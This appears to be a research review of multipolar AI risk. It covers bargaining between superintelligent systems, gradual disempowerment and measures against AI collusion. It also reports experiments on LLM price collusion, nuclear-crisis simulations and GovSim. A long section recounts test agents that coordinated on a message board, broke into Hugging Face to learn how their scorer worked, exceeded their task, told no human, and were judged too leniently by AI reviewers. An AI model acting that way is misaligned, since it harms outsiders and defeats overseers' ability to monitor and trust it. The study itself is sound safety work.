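Having several systems might still be safer than having one, since at least one of them might be aligned. Cappelen and colleagues set out a simple model of this. Suppose each superintelligent system has a 20% chance of being aligned, a number chosen only for illustration. With one system, humans have a 20% chance of getting all the resources and an 80% chance of dying out. With many, about a fifth will be aligned, and these can bargain for a fifth of the resources, so humans survive. Most people would prefer a guaranteed fifth of the resources to a 20% chance of getting them all.

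Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons why rivalry between AI systems might not protect humans. First, the systems might fight instead of bargaining. Second, it might be easy for misaligned systems to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around. Third, aligned systems might be less capable, which would weaken their position. They conclude that it is hard to say whether one system or several would be better for humans.

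The model's arithmetic also assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others', but developers use similar methods and data, so a method that fails for one system may fail for all of them. If the systems always succeed or fail together, 20 are no safer than one. Bayesian Investor considers a related plan to build a huge number of AI systems with roughly human values and hope that their mistakes cancel out. The post calls it "wildly optimistic" to expect those mistakes to be mostly unrelated.

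Mohseni argues that one well-aligned system isn't enough to protect humans, even if it starts with most of the resources. When several systems care about humans, each would rather another system provided for them. In his model, a system therefore gives resources to humans only when every system that cares more has already given all it has. The systems that give less keep more and grow faster.

Suppose system A cares about humans and has 90 units of resources, while system B doesn't care about them and has 10. Both earn 10% a year, but A gives half of its earnings to humans, so A grows by 5% a year and B by 10%. B overtakes A after about 47 years. After a century, A holds about 8% of their combined resources, although B never took anything from it.

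Whether humans are worse off depends on what they need. In this example, their share of everything the systems earn falls from 45% to 4%, but the yearly gift grows from 4.5 units to almost 600. Humans would be far richer than at the start if those units could buy all they needed, but if they had to bid against B for a fixed amount of land, they might lose it. Mohseni holds total output constant in his model, so a falling share there always means humans get less.

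Cappelen and colleagues imagine a bargain that divides resources, whereas Mohseni imagines endless competition. If A and B had made a binding agreement at the start to keep their holdings at 90% and 10%, A could have kept supporting humans without falling behind. An agreement may therefore protect humans better than peaceful rivalry does when at least one party cares about them.

### Losing influence without an enemy

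In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, though no single person or machine is the cause. In one, competitive pressure to produce drives automated companies to trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

Critch defines a "robust agent-agnostic process" as one that is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts". Wars and economies are his most obvious examples. If one company in the web decided to slow down, another would take its place. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that roles such as producer and consumer, and market features such as monopolies, regulation and unions, explain the outcome better than particular firms' choices do.

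Even if each company's AI is aligned with its owners, companies can harm people who aren't their owners. An aligned company could be just as automated and productive as the others and spend its profits on whatever its shareholders wanted, but many people own no shares.

Humans can suffer because AI systems fail to agree. Suppose there are 100 companies, and each can gain 1 unit by polluting a river, which makes people downstream lose 5 units. Each company's AI counts a unit lost by those people as 0.1 of its own. It weighs a gain of 1 against a harm of 0.5, so it pollutes. Together the companies gain 100 units and people lose 500. If all 100 agreed to stop, each would give up 1 unit and prevent harm that its AI counts as 50. As with the 20 systems that each cared a little about humans, all would prefer the agreement, but none has a reason to stop alone.

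*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that doesn't require hostile AI systems or any single breakthrough. States, economies and cultures have served people partly because they relied on human work and thought. As AI takes over that work, these institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Mohseni compares this to how states that depend little on taxing their citizens tend to be less accountable to them.

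This could happen without anyone intending it. A government might automate its tax office to save money, a company might replace its managers to keep up with a competitor, and voters might approve of both. Each decision could be sensible, yet people could find years later that strikes and boycotts no longer had much effect.

This also makes the danger hard to guard against. As Cappelen and colleagues report, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that people who want to ban dangerous steps need to identify a step that is clearly dangerous. If the risk builds up slowly, each advance in AI may raise it only slightly.

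*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one assume AI progress will continue without interruption while humans lose influence. People losing their jobs and political influence might vote to slow AI down while they still had enough votes, and social disorder might slow it even if they didn't try. But a country that slowed down could fall behind its rivals, so the competition that causes the problem also makes it harder to stop.

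### The case for checks and balances

The Foresight Institute favours checks and balances mainly because it thinks the alternative, a takeover of the world by one power, is worse. Bayesian Investor quotes its book *Gaming the Future*, which says such a takeover is unlikely to be benevolent because powerful positions attract people who want power. Foresight would prevent even the best version "at all costs". Bayesian Investor disagrees, and would much rather live under an AI dictator with Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead.

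A balance of power can give a weak party more influence than its size suggests. Suppose system A controls 48% of the world's resources, system B 47% and humans 5%, and whoever has a majority gets its way. Any two of the three can form a majority, so both systems have a reason to seek human support. But if A has 60%, it doesn't need allies. Humans also lose their influence if A and B join forces, as Yudkowsky expects.

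Rivals may be able to preserve a rough balance of power. Wu (2022) argues in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that it usually takes less time to learn to resist a new weapon or technology than to dominate the world with it. For example, the US had the atomic bomb first but never controlled the world. But superintelligent systems might develop much faster than countries do, and a lead of a few months could then be decisive.

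Bayesian Investor notes that the checks in the US constitution work because politicians have a limited ability to collude. AI systems might be much better at colluding, so Bayesian Investor discusses Eric Drexler's proposals for making it difficult. People would have several different systems suggest answers and others criticise them, so that a single honest critic could expose a bad answer. The systems would carry no memories from one problem to the next, and each would receive only the information it needed for its task.

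These measures don't look too expensive, but Bayesian Investor doubts that a typical software developer would bother with them unless worry about collusion became widespread. Bayesian Investor gives a 50% chance that the measures would allow enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice.

Even a lasting balance of power between AI systems protects humans only if the systems have some reason to include humans in it. Bayesian Investor remarks that a better balance of power among humans does little for chimpanzees. The Amish, a Christian group that avoids much modern technology, are a more encouraging example. They have far less power than the people around them, but they can negotiate lower medical fees because they credibly promise not to sue. They are thriving in North America, though they couldn't sustain their culture in Europe.

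## What present AI agents do to outsiders when they cooperate or compete

The available evidence comes from today's AI agents, which already deal with one another, because nobody can observe superintelligent systems doing so. The relevant cases are those where two or more agents cooperate or clash and an outsider bears some of the harm. These agents are far less capable than superintelligent systems, so the evidence can only show tendencies that current training produces. Most of them were also pursuing a goal that somebody had set, so an agent that ignores an outsider may be doing so because of its instructions rather than any goal it would pursue on its own.

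### Sellers that keep prices high

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents, both built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and it could write notes for its next turn. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting that it cooperate with its rival or revealing that the rival was also an AI. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

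Each product cost 1 unit of money to make. Firms that competed fully would charge 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge 1.92. Under the experiment's demand formula, each firm earns about 34 a round if both charge 1.92. If one cuts its price to 1.65, it earns about 41 that round and the other earns 20. If the other retaliates and both end up charging 1.47, each earns about 22.

The two sellers are therefore in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means keeping the price up. Customers are the outsiders. When the price rises from 1.47 to 1.92, the share of potential customers who buy something falls from about 94% to about 73%, and those who still buy pay more.

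Fish and colleagues tried two wordings of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In one, they warned the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they reminded it that a lower price than the competitor's usually means more sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both wordings, but the warning about profitability led to higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to total profits close to the highest possible.

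In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the wording about profitability.

| | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Full competition | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2, warned not to undermine profitability | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| One owner of both firms | 1.92 | 33.8 |

GPT-5.2's average price was about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the price a single owner would charge. The tendency had persisted through two years of progress. Fish and colleagues report also finding it, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

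They then looked for what kept prices high. On average, an agent followed its rival's price cuts and increases, and the response faded over several rounds. A seller that expects this has less to gain from cutting its price. Some agents also wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war.

To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. This raised the agent's price substantially, while sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the notes mentioned price wars, so worry about them is probably only part of the explanation.

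The agents in *Algorithmic Collusion* each sold one product. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents divided up the market when they chose how much of several products to produce. This is also bad for customers, because the only seller of a product needn't worry about being undercut. According to Fish and colleagues, language models in an experiment by the company Andon Labs colluded more directly, by communicating with each other.

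A shop owner could easily cause this kind of harm without meaning to. When asked whether using it to set prices would lead sellers to collude, ChatGPT said it wouldn't. Several owners could each believe that answer, give their agents an ordinary instruction to make money, and end up overcharging their customers.

These experiments are good evidence that AI agents can settle on terms that hurt outsiders without being hostile or even talking to each other. They are weaker evidence about AI systems' own goals, because the agents were told to pursue profit and did so. The markets were also very simple, with two sellers, no new competitors and no regulator.

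The customers had some protection because they could refuse to buy. At a price of 3, fewer than 4 in 100 would have bought anything, so even a single owner of both firms had a good reason not to charge more than 1.92. Humans with nothing to withhold from an AI system wouldn't have this protection.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to OpenAI to study what the agents had done and why, and reported its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

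OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a program by using one particular flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone. But many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't let anyone in. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They got deep into the company's systems and posted some of its private records on the board.

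The agents had already worked out the answers they needed to submit, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with their tasks, because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a check, and the agents could have passed by just submitting their answers.

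METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
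| Restarting the program they were meant to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Under each of these motives, the agents thought Hugging Face had something they could use and gave its interests very little weight. None of the motives involves wanting to harm the company. This resembles the usual argument for why an AI system that doesn't care about humans would take the resources they need to live.

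Many of the agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents that were using the board before the attack soon joined in.

A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, though it kept exploring the company's systems.

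In one case, the group's own rules protected an outsider even while most of the agents were attacking a company. An agent had come across login details for an email account and considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

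None of the agents told a human what was going on. METR found only three to six that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, some saw no obvious way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

The case has limits as evidence. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was mostly cooperation between copies with very similar tasks rather than a bargain between systems with different goals. The models were also operating under reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe.

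The attack ended without the agents deciding to stop it. A large share of them, including the main organisers, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### How the agents worked together

The agents in July introduced themselves, asked for help and took on jobs that other agents suggested. When several agents shared equipment, one could be named its owner, and others could ask for a pause or veto a change. The agents did not read each other's code or prove that they would keep their word, though earlier arguments about deals between AI systems focused on whether the systems could do these things.

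These rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody objected within about 40 seconds. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. After this, some agents began signing their messages with a cryptographic key, which let others check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys, although one seems to have trusted a signed message without checking the signature.

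METR was surprised that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, and suggests that they shared a lot of unspoken context because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. This fits Thane Ruthenis's story of the two industrial nations, which divided up a tribe's land partly because they understood each other's hints. But understanding such short messages is easiest for copies of one model, and might be much harder for agents from rival developers.

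Many agents also took risks for one another. Some ran experiments that could make them fail their own task but would give the others useful information. One agent with little to gain promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the results would save hundreds of agents, and the first agent appears to have agreed.

The volunteers may have given up less than their apparent loyalty suggests, because many were running out of time or believed they had already spoiled their chances with the scorer. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that came up with one type of risky experiment cancelled its own shortly before finishing, because it put the chance of ruining its task at perhaps more than 20% and saw little benefit for anyone.

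Potter and colleagues deliberately tested seven models for loyalty to other models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a working paper. In a staged test like this, a model may be playing a part its prompt suggests. The agents in July had prompts about breaking into programs, not about helping friends, so their behaviour is harder to dismiss as acting. However, an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and METR didn't investigate how far this explained what they did.

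The records were so long that METR's team had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One copy described an agent's attempt to slip harmful code into a private Hugging Face project but didn't make clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the matter, said the first might have made the attempt sound too serious, because the other agents on the board had approved.

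The team saw no sign that its AI analysts were lying, but admitted it might not have noticed. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI system that checks another's designs approves them in exchange for half the universe. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had no such deal with the agents they were checking but were still too lenient, which suggests that an AI inspector can fail humans without any bargain.

### Simulated nuclear crises

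The agents in July were on the same side, but in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two opposing nuclear-armed powers in a crisis. He used GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's action, announced an intention and then chose an action at the same time as its opponent. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

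No model ever gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, a model reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare but did happen, and Payne found that the models treated using nuclear weapons as just another option rather than as something forbidden. They also tried to deceive each other, announcing peaceful intentions while preparing to escalate.

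Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. When both sides had a record of doing what they said, conflict sped up. This counts against the hope that AI systems will avoid war once they can believe each other. A believable promise of peace helps, but a believable threat can persuade the other side to strike first.

The outsiders who would have died in these wars were imaginary, and the models may have treated the wars as a game to win, as many human players would. The scoring also encouraged this, because every game had a winner and a loser. A knockout ended 86% of the games, and the two sides' final standing decided the rest. Real rivals can often both gain from a settlement, so an experiment in which one side must win is a poor test of whether they would reach one.

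The simulations show that models trained to be helpful and harmless will choose terrible options in a role that seems to call for them. A government that asked such a model for advice in a crisis would have reason to worry about this, though the simulations don't measure how likely AI systems are to start a war. Payne also cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China.

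### Sharing a common resource

Cooperation between agents can also be harmless or useful. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents, all running on the same language model, share a renewable resource and can talk to each other. Each agent's goal is to take as much as it can, but the resource runs out if they take too much in total.

Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to 100 tonnes. Five fishers can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain. Those double to 50, and the next month's catch empties the lake.

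Most of the models used up the resource. Only the largest and most powerful ever sustained it, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Being able to talk was key to success. These models were from 2024, and today's are much more capable, so the exact figure matters less than the pattern.

The agents may have failed because they couldn't foresee the results of their choices, rather than out of greed. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) considers this possibility. One way to test it is to tell each agent the most it can take without shrinking the resource if everyone takes the same amount, which is 10 tonnes in the example. This information gives the agent no new reason to care about the others, so if it then fishes less, poor foresight was at least part of the problem.

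Researchers have since given agents institutions like those humans use, hoping that suitable rules could let agents sustain a resource they would otherwise ruin. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) cites experiments with elected leaders, sanctions and reputations.

Agents need much the same skill to keep a lake full of fish as to keep prices high. In both cases, each agent gives up a quick gain because it expects the group to do better in the long run if they all hold back. A fisher who leaves fish in the lake also leaves some for people who come later, while a seller who won't cut prices takes money from customers. More capable models may become better at both, which could help or hurt outsiders.

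GovSim doesn't test how agents treat outsiders, because everyone who depends on the simulated resource takes part. Five agents that shared the lake perfectly might still drive away a village that also fished there.

### What changed the results

Small differences in agents' instructions could greatly affect outsiders. Fish and colleagues also ran auctions in which two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both. They told all the agents to maximise long-run profit, but reminded some that lower bids mean higher profits when they win, and others that higher bids win more often. With the first reminder, each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value, which left the seller with about 77%. With the second, each bidder made 0.6% and the seller got nearly all of the value.

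Other changes to the wording had no such effect. In theory, less patient sellers should find it harder to keep prices high. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit was always better than later profit, but the average price stayed at 1.69. These agents were also 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars in their notes, perhaps because the instruction had made them think about the future. Anyone who rewords a prompt to protect outsiders would need to test the result.

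Prices also depended on which agents were paired. When an agent with the warning about profitability faced one with the reminder about lower prices, both still charged more than the competitive price. But the agent with the reminder charged less and earned more, and its rival charged less than it would have against an agent with the same warning. A more competitive agent can thus do well at the expense of a more cooperative one, and customers benefit.

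In the nuclear crises, deadlines reversed some results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. Overall, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Payne describes one model, evidently GPT-5.2, as passive in open-ended crises but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it was about to lose. A model that behaves peacefully in one test may therefore behave very differently when waiting means defeat, and Fearon expects a declining power to attack in that same situation.

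Models from different companies also behaved differently. Payne cites an earlier study he did with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's model exploited partners that cooperated. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when exploited, and Anthropic's model adapted to its opponent. They all played the same kind of game, so the payoffs alone didn't determine their behavior.

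A more direct test of whether goals matter would keep the agents and the market the same and change only how much the sellers cared about customers. Fish and colleagues gave all their sellers profit as the main goal, but their demand formula allows a rough prediction. Two sellers acting as one would charge about 1.92 if they didn't care about customers at all, and about 1.77 if they weighed customers' losses half as heavily as their own. In this market, a little care would therefore help customers a little, but to bring the price down to the competitive 1.47 through care alone, the sellers would have to weigh customers' losses about 0.89 times as heavily as their own.
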